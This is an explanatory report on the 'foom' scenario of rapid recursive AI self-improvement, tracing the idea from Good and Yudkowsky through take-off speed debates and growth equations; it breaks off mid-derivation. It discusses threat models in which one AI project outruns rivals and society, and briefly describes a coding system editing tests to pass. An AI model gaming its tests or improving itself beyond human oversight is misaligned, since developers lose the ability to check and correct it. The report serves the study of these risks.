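# The foom scenario: the case for rapid AI self-improvement, and how researchers find partners to work on its risks

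## What foom means and where the idea came from

Foom is the informal name for a scenario in which AI systems about as capable as human researchers improve AI so quickly that superintelligence arrives within months or less. The word imitates the sound of something going up all at once. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used it for AI in blog posts in 2008. For decades, the people who discussed the scenario were mostly a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and regulars on internet forums, but by 2026 the largest AI companies were describing parts of it as their own plans.

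### The vocabulary

One example of foom would begin in January, with an AI company that has a system able to do AI research about as well as its best employees. The company runs ten thousand copies. By March the copies have found a cheaper way to train models, and the company uses it to train a successor that is a better researcher. That system's successor arrives in May, and by August the company has a system that beats the best human specialists at physics, programming, negotiation and nearly everything else. Most of the field's other terms refer to parts of this scenario.

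The August system is a *superintelligence*. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined this as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to showing good sense and dealing with others. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster falls far short of this because it excels only at chess.

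The company gets from January to August through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, and the better AI then does that work better still. ("Self" is used loosely here, because the January system helps to build a new system and may not itself change.) A modest example is a model that speeds up the code the company will use to train the next model.

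This loop might produce an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid escalation in which a gain that once took a year takes six months and the next one takes less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described it as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. The growth doesn't have to be infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expects something to halt any real explosion, possibly well short of the limits of intelligence. The loop can also run without an explosion, if each round yields less than the one before and the gains fizzle out.

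*Take-off* is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum where much of this discussion took place, defines a soft take-off as one that lasts years or decades and a hard take-off as one that lasts minutes, days or months. The more common terms now are slow and fast. "Fast take-off" describes only the speed, whereas "foom" also specifies the cause, which is self-improvement. A fast take-off could in principle have another cause, such as a system suddenly gaining access to a thousand times more computing power.

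Take-off is hard to measure by the calendar because nobody agrees on when "human-level" begins. Existing systems are superhuman at some tasks and clumsy at others. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on world output instead. Take-off is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At growth of 3 per cent a year, output doubles about every 23 years. A four-year doubling needs roughly 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be the fastest global growth in recorded history. It counts as slow because the world would have several years of extraordinary growth as a warning before output doubled in a single year.

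The two definitions can give different results. Suppose weaker AI doubles world output over four years, and then one company's system goes from human-level to superintelligent in six months. That take-off is fast by the calendar but slow by Christiano's test. Quite a few arguments between believers and sceptics turn out to be about which definition they had in mind. From here on, "fast" and "slow" refer to calendar time unless Christiano's name is attached.

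*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for every test its program passes, and the system learns to edit the tests. It is then pursuing passed tests instead of the working software its developers wanted. With a system this weak, somebody notices and fixes the problem.

### How companies improve AI systems

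Whether AI could take over AI research depends on what the research consists of. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts all the numbers to make the predictions slightly less wrong. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months.

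The next stage is post-training, where one important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Engineers then build a scaffold around the finished model, using ordinary software that lets the model run programs, keep notes and hand tasks to other copies of itself.

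A company can make its next model better by using more or better *training compute*, the total amount of arithmetic used in training. This mostly means buying chips and electricity. Software can't build a chip factory, but it can use existing chips more efficiently. Ord's early examples of AI contributing to AI include a 2022 system that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

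Better *algorithms* do more with the same chips. If a new training method reaches last year's capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Ord's list includes work from 2016 in which AI found better optimisation algorithms, the rules for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Algorithms matter a great deal to the foom argument because a company can run a better one on hardware it already owns.

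*Data* used to mean text that people had written, but models increasingly produce it too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count training on self-generated data among the ways AI systems already help improve themselves. A model can also write practice problems and the programs that check the answers.

Researchers also run *experiments*. Most ideas for improving a model fail, and no one knows which until they try, so researchers test ideas on small, cheap models and scale up the few that work. An AI agent can write the code for such a test, launch it, read the results and try again, though it still has to wait for each test to finish. According to Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, the researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the leading companies are probably working on having agents run experiments on smaller models, with people supplying ideas but no longer carrying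 each one out by hand.

*Researchers* do the work other than coding. They choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when a line of work is no longer worth pursuing. If an AI could do both this work and the coding, a company would have little need for human involvement. The most contested claims about present systems concern their ability to do the researchers' work.

These routes also differ in how long each loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. Ord doubts that the very short loops would get far alone, because they change only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning the scaffold around an unchanged model should run out of improvements fairly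 soon.

Someone then has to measure whether the new model is better, and by how much. This is usually done with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better. A *capabilities index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI.

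Epoch's method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Every model gets a capability C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. Epoch then picks the values that best fit all known results under the rule

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half on it. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, an old model and a new one can be compared on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't "twice as capable" as one at 75, and people mostly look at how many points the best models gain in a year. An index also misses whatever its benchmarks miss. Salvaggio complains that the tests behind claims of acceleration favour problems with automatically checkable answers, which are the kind that companies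 train on. Such tests hardly measure skill at choosing a research question.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The foom scenario has its roots in a three-sentence argument published in 1965 by Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces this proviso in full.

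Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, which proved wrong. His expectation, stated in the abstract, that the first such machine would incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has proved much more accurate. The weak point of his argument is the word "unquestionably", because even if a machine can design a better one, it's still unclear how much better the new machine would be or how long the design would take. Good's famous passage gives no numbers for either.

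In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, set out a series of milestones running from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where modern AI research began, to a machine many times as capable as the entire computer science community. A machine that could usefully work on its own improvement came early in the series, though he acknowledged that attempts so far had disappointed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several areas but had not come up with good rules of thumb for itself.

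His model of what would follow human-level AI needs two equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial scientists. The constant A makes x double every four years when the community has its original, all-human size. More scientists make computing get cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more scientists. In the solution to the two equations, c reaches infinity on a definite date. If each year's budget would buy, at starting prices, a second community as large as the human one, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of the money it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, so the timing depends more on the feedback loop than on the budget.

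Solomonoff did not believe this infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He instead estimated that the community would be at least 100 times its original size after 11 years. Adding up his intervals puts that last milestone between 2022 and 2076.

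Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the idea to a much wider audience with a 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he called its arrival the Singularity, a word Stanislaw Ulam remembered John von Neumann using in the 1950s about technological progress in general. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He also wrote that no runaway would follow if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues supposed. In that case, growth in hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not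 automate the design work.

Yudkowsky turned the forecast into a research problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI might pass the human level "very quickly by the standards of human timescales". He treated this as a constraint on design, since a safety method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false might work for a while but would fail later. He used "Friendly AI" to mean systems whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however capable the systems are. Much of what people now call alignment descends from this idea.

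Yudkowsky made the case for speed seven years later in a series of posts. In one of them, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. The total interest earned grows linearly if the owner spends each payment, but exponentially if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky expected that if a mind improved its own ability to improve, its progress would either speed up far more sharply than that or peter out, with little chance of anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this with him at length in GreaterWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

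The AI in that post rewrites its own source code. A commenter objected that a working AI would probably have little code to rewrite, because a learning process would create the mind itself, which would consist mostly of a vast number of coefficients that nobody, including the AI, could follow. That describes a large language model fairly well, and it is why companies now pursue the loop mostly by training a successor. Another commenter had already replied that this makes little difference, since an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "self".

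### From forums to company plans

The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers a wide range of activities. At one end, a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training script. At the other, an AI chooses the research direction, runs the experiments and trains a successor that takes over the work, with no person involved. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, found that the leading companies define the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous version. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that the mild kind had been going on for years. A company and a critic can therefore disagree about whether the same system shows recursive self-improvement, and both be right by their own definitions.

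The research literature covers a similarly wide range. Chen and colleagues include everything from AI systems that revise their own outputs to AI systems that conduct AI research. They also offer a useful test, which is that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". For a bug fix, the signal is that the program runs, but it is much less clear what the signal would be for choosing a research direction.

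Ord uses the term for the entire range, including loops that fizzle out, and this report does the same. *Fully automated* recursive self-improvement is the version that involves no people.

By 2026 discussion of the fully automated version had moved from forum posts to conferences and company announcements. Ord cites a panel at that year's World Economic Forum with Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as an example of how openly leading companies now talk about AI building its successor. Fortune reported that in September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" and Anthropic published a figure for how much of its model research Claude was leading.

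In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on AI with recursive self-improvement. The organisers came from universities and from companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta, and they accepted 110 papers, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026). A talk in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) presented PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can post-train language models by themselves. The abstract from ICLR (2026) describes the subject as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems".

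Much of the work at the workshop was modest by Good's standards, such as agents with better memory or models that learn from their own practice games. Even so, some people found the event alarming. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy" that this research was happening at all, and complained that the field was treating it like an arcane maths problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer, but said that the work was at an early stage and that they wanted a broad range of methods. The conference's abstract groups contributions under five headings, none of them safety. The ICLR workshop site (2026) has a sixth, for alignment, security and safety. It is unclear whether Krueger's criticism influenced the addition.

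Krueger and Zhuge disagree partly about how close today's loops are to the one Good described. If today's loops could plausibly grow into that one soon, alignment research has to be ready before they do, and very few people work on alignment under that assumption. This raises the questions of whether the scenario is plausible and how people who think so find partners to work on it.

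## The argument for a fast take-off, premise by premise

Good went from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in three sentences, and he left a lot out. With the missing steps put in, the case for foom has seven premises:

1. AI systems become about as good at AI research as the people who do it now.
2. The companies that own these systems put them to work on AI research.
3. Each gain makes further gains possible, quickly enough for the whole rise to take months.
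4. No input from outside the loop, such as chips or electricity, stops it on the way.
5. There is a lot of room above human level.
6. The rise outruns society's ability to respond.
7. One project pulls far ahead of the rest.

Foom depends on only the first five premises. The last two are about how it would affect everyone else. If ten companies reached superintelligence in the same summer, and every government had a plan ready, that would still be foom, though a less frightening kind. So it's a mistake to dismiss the scenario because no single company could take over the world, or to believe in it because governments are slow.

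Five premises are still a lot. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give foom only about 33 per cent. If they were sure of four but gave the other one 10 per cent, they should give foom 10 per cent.

### Getting the loop started

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave two main reasons to expect human-level AI eventually. First, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Second, the brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

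Foom could start with AI that is below human level in some respects. Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, and programming is his main example. If good programmers can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can do the same, then programming ability could explode even if the first systems were bad at politics. Other abilities would rise with it only if they are correlated with programming ability, or if a good enough programmer could build a system that has them. Chalmers finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy. A runaway coding system would therefore become a superintelligence only if its skill carried over to nearly everything else, which is an extra assumption.

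The argument also assumes that someone would put such systems to work on AI research. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People might ban the work or lose interest in it, and the machines might decline to build their own successors. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the American government wouldn't stop the research, because stopping would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This premise looks much more likely to hold now than it did in 2010, because leading companies announce automated research as a goal.

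### How much each gain helps with the next

Chalmers considers the *proportionality thesis* the most crucial assumption. It says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a team builds a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If the thesis holds, that system can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and after 49 rounds the result is more than 100 times as intelligent as the team. If each round instead yields half the percentage gain of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

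Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this sort may be the most serious obstacle within the loop. His main reason for optimism is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He says Alan Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to "nothing of importance". In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers still called the proportionality thesis the key issue.

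He cautiously defines "soon after" as within decades, so a reader could accept every step of his argument and still expect a slow take-off. To argue for a faster one, he adds that the AI would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also quotes an early argument of Yudkowsky's in which computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point. The argument also assumes that only the designers' thinking takes time, but manufacturing the chips takes time too.

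*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) clarifies the role of delay with an example from nuclear physics. The first man-made chain reaction took place in Chicago in 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. The Chicago pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down.

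The reaction grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from fission products that took a while to break down. The rest, the prompt neutrons, had a k of just 0.9946 and couldn't have kept the reaction going alone. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster with the same return per round, purely because the rounds would have been shorter. A company that has to build a chip factory before each new AI system is like the pile, whose growth depended on the late neutrons. If the system can improve a lot by rewriting software or moving to rented servers, that delay disappears. Yudkowsky calls such a system "prompt critical".

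Yudkowsky uses the nuclear pile to classify people's views, while acknowledging that uranium proves nothing about minds. If k is below 1, progress fizzles. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy until it doubles every year or even every month. Yudkowsky calls this combustion and attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If prompt k is far above 1, the first system to get good returns on improving itself pulls far ahead of all the others.

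Yudkowsky defends the last of these partly on the basis of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains don't seem to have collapsed. People also couldn't reinvest their discoveries in their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers didn't let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to do the equivalent. He admits that the evolutionary part is "incredibly oversimplified" when put this briefly. It also relies on how hard the steps were for natural selection, which may be a poor guide to how hard the next ones are for engineers.

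Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of improvement takes. If a company doubles the effort and recalcitrance halves, the system improves four times as fast.

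Suppose outside researchers alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system has just become good enough to contribute as much effort as they do. Call its intelligence at that moment 1. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, then

dI/dt = a(1 + I) × I,

where the 1 in brackets is the outside researchers' effort, the I beside it is the AI's own, and multiplying by the second I is the same as dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I. The constant a is set by the 18 months. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, and the next two doublings take 4.7 and 2.7. It has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

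The dramatic speed-up here comes almost entirely from assuming that the work keeps getting easier. If recalcitrance stays constant, the same fraction gives ordinary exponential growth, which could be quite slow. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the last.

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the Vanderbilt University philosopher Thorstad (2024), is the most thorough attack on these arguments. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, but he objects to the assumed growth rates. Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance by imagining that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold twice as many transistors every two years. In fact, the effort grew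 enormously. Thorstad cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept the trend going by spending far more on research. So recalcitrance was rising, which in Bostrom's own fraction means slower growth for a given amount of effort. This seems decisive against Bostrom's evidence, but it leaves open what happens when AI supplies the effort.

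Thorstad thinks the same thing would happen there, because good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He attributes the decline to the problems getting harder, not to the researchers, so artificial researchers would face it too. Bottlenecks and physical limits would slow them further. He also objects that Chalmers relies on a single example from the early days of computing, when discoveries were easier to make, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer. As an example of how extrapolation can go wrong, he cites a well-known 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had.

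One decent reply from believers is that a discovery in AI, unlike a new drug, can add to the supply of researchers. Progress can then speed up even while ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad himself points out that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. The disagreement is then about which grows faster, and examples from agriculture and medicine can't settle that.

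He also attacks a stronger hypothesis, which requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Foom can stop well short of that, because a system only needs to be far better than the best specialists. Even a modest gain in intelligence would go a long way toward that if the system also ran much faster than a person and in many copies.

Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker than it looks. He cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements. In chess and Go, he measures improvement by Elo rating, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there's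 almost certainly another scale on which it doesn't. Whether the system can now do a decade of research in a year matters more than whether its intelligence has "doubled".

### Room above human level

Few people on either side dispute that greater-than-human intelligence is possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of intelligence, and he sees little reason to think human thought is anywhere near what physics allows. He considers the possibility that humans are at a local peak, where any small change would reduce intelligence. But intelligence can vary in so many ways that some series of small changes would probably still increase it, and a designer, unlike natural selection, can also jump to a promising design that is very different.

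*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* raises a more specific worry, that a language model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will become extremely good at imitating human writers but won't imitate superhuman ones, because there are none in the data. The post expects any way around this to be slow. This worry was more serious when companies trained models almost entirely to imitate. A model that also practises on problems with checkable answers can find methods that nobody wrote down. The argument still has some force when it comes to judging which research is worth doing, because no program can check the answer.

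How quickly AI would cross the human range is a separate question from how far beyond it AI could go, and the best-documented case is Go. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warns that single runs like this can make progress look misleadingly fast. From the Go results, he estimates that ten times the computing power improves a program by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players vary in skill. On that basis, a program would need 30 to 300 times the computing power to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond any human.

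For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects closer to 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held for the full climb of 5.5 standard deviations, by his figures, the multiple would be nearly 40,000. So people who agree that AI could go far beyond top human experts can still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how much it would take to get there.

### How sudden the jump would be

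In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues against a sudden jump on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before a company has AI that can do all of its research, some company will have AI that can do 90 per cent of it, and before that 80 per cent. Each of these systems would be very valuable, so companies would already have used them to speed up research and made many of the discoveries that the foom story places in the final months. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would also transform the economy and warfare almost as much, so the incredibly intelligent one would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

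Christiano is less sure of this than his reputation suggests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky's reactor example suggests one reply to Christiano's argument. As Fermi's team drew the control rod out a few inches at a time, the neutron level rose a little and then steadied after each step. Then they drew it out another twelve inches and the level kept climbing. Every earlier version of the pile was only slightly worse, but in each of them the level had stopped rising. If AI research has a similar threshold, a long series of slightly worse systems could give very little warning. Christiano's argument is strongest if usefulness rises smoothly with capability, which it may well do, since a system that does half of a researcher's work is already valuable.

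Smooth progress can also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the height changes little from one millimetre to the next but nobody would want to try it. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within another year. Most people outside the debate would find even this gradualist forecast alarmingly quick.

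Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a sudden jump that doesn't depend on a long research loop. Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, says Byrnes expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. Byrnes worries about a different kind of AI, based on what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

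Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these had much to do with life on the savannah. If somebody works out the algorithm, Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first version that does anything impressive and superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which, by his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years. He also expects the new kind of AI to need very little computing power, hence his subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement".

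Byrnes calls this foom, but strictly speaking he is predicting a fast take-off with a different cause, since AI improving AI plays almost no part in it. A small human team could do the last 30 person-years of work itself, so proof that AI self-improvement stalls would hardly weaken his view. His argument depends instead on an algorithm that nobody has, and on his guess about how little work would remain once someone had most of it.

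Greenblatt's reply essentially applies Christiano's argument to this case. He says weaker versions of the new algorithm will come first, and companies will combine them with language models and run them on enormous clusters of chips. He argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone will have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. He is also unpersuaded by the argument from simplicity. The core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of work to get from there to today's systems.

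Byrnes agrees that the new AI would work worse before it worked better. But he thinks the early versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. He also challenges gradualists to name something that would let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. The first systems to match top experts might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time.

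Other commenters argued about whether the algorithm could have one crucial missing piece. One pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. Another answered that engineers needn't copy those innovations in the same order, and that someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

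Both arguments seem reasonable, which suggests how little anyone knows about an algorithm that hasn't been invented. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Greenblatt objects that his view doesn't depend much on that assumption. He expects a take-off of six months to a few years, with some chance that it lasts about a decade, and much of that range would be fast in calendar time.

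### Leaving everyone else behind

Even a small lead can matter a great deal during a fast take-off. Suppose two companies improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. The leader needs no advantage beyond its head start, but its rival must be unable to copy it. Whether rivals could copy a leader was one of the main points on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008.

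Hanson opened his argument in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* by asking the reader to picture a venture capitalist looking at the business plan of an imaginary firm called UberTool. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the collection in 2013. UberTool planned to make tools that helped to make better tools, keep the best ones to itself, and work in private until it could burst out and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in all of history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

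Hanson then gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart had the right idea decades early, his team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a few brilliant ideas won't carry one team very far ahead. He asked why a small group of AI minds should do any better if AI is like this.

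Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete. He attributed much of the difference between it and AI self-improvement to what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. A better mouse helps an engineer a little but leaves the engineer's brain the same, while an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the thinking. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

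Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow one competitor's lead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added several more. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins help with later ones. It shrinks when information leaks to rivals, when everyone uses the same standards, and when firms depend on each other for supplies. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier changes mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

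It should be possible to check which of them recent AI supports, but much of the evidence is secret. When Byrnes asked in 2025 for a list of the improvements that let companies get the same results from less computing, Greenblatt replied that much of it was proprietary, and that nobody understood very well what the gains since GPT-3 consisted of. Outsiders therefore can't say with much confidence whether the gains came from a few large insights or thousands of small ones. The secrecy counts slightly against Hanson, whose argument relied on leaks.

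*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that even a self-improvement loop that works well leads to a single dominant project only if it's the fastest way to make progress. If a company can advance more quickly by buying chips, hiring people and learning from others, it stays dependent on the rest of the world, which advances with it.

Society could fall behind the technology even in a fairly gradual take-off, with no AI company more than a few weeks ahead of the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would face new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to claim resources in space, and would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If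 the century of progress took four years, technology would advance by fifty years' worth in the two years it might take to pass a law.

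## The mathematics of self-improvement that speeds up or fades

Thorstad and the believers he criticises disagree about whether AI would increase the supply of researchers faster than research gets harder. To compare these rates, people who study self-improvement mostly use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### The threshold for speeding up

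Applied to AI and written in Ord's notation, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, so dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each one is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas or wait for each other, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

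The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β).

At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same researchers produce. With any β above zero, growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed. Jones argued that technological growth had stayed steady because a growing population kept supplying more researchers.

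For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the *return to research*, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one per cent more research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the return is 2.

Now suppose a company's AI systems do all the research. Their total labour is the compute they run on multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. An algorithm that halves the computing each copy needs lets the company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

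growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

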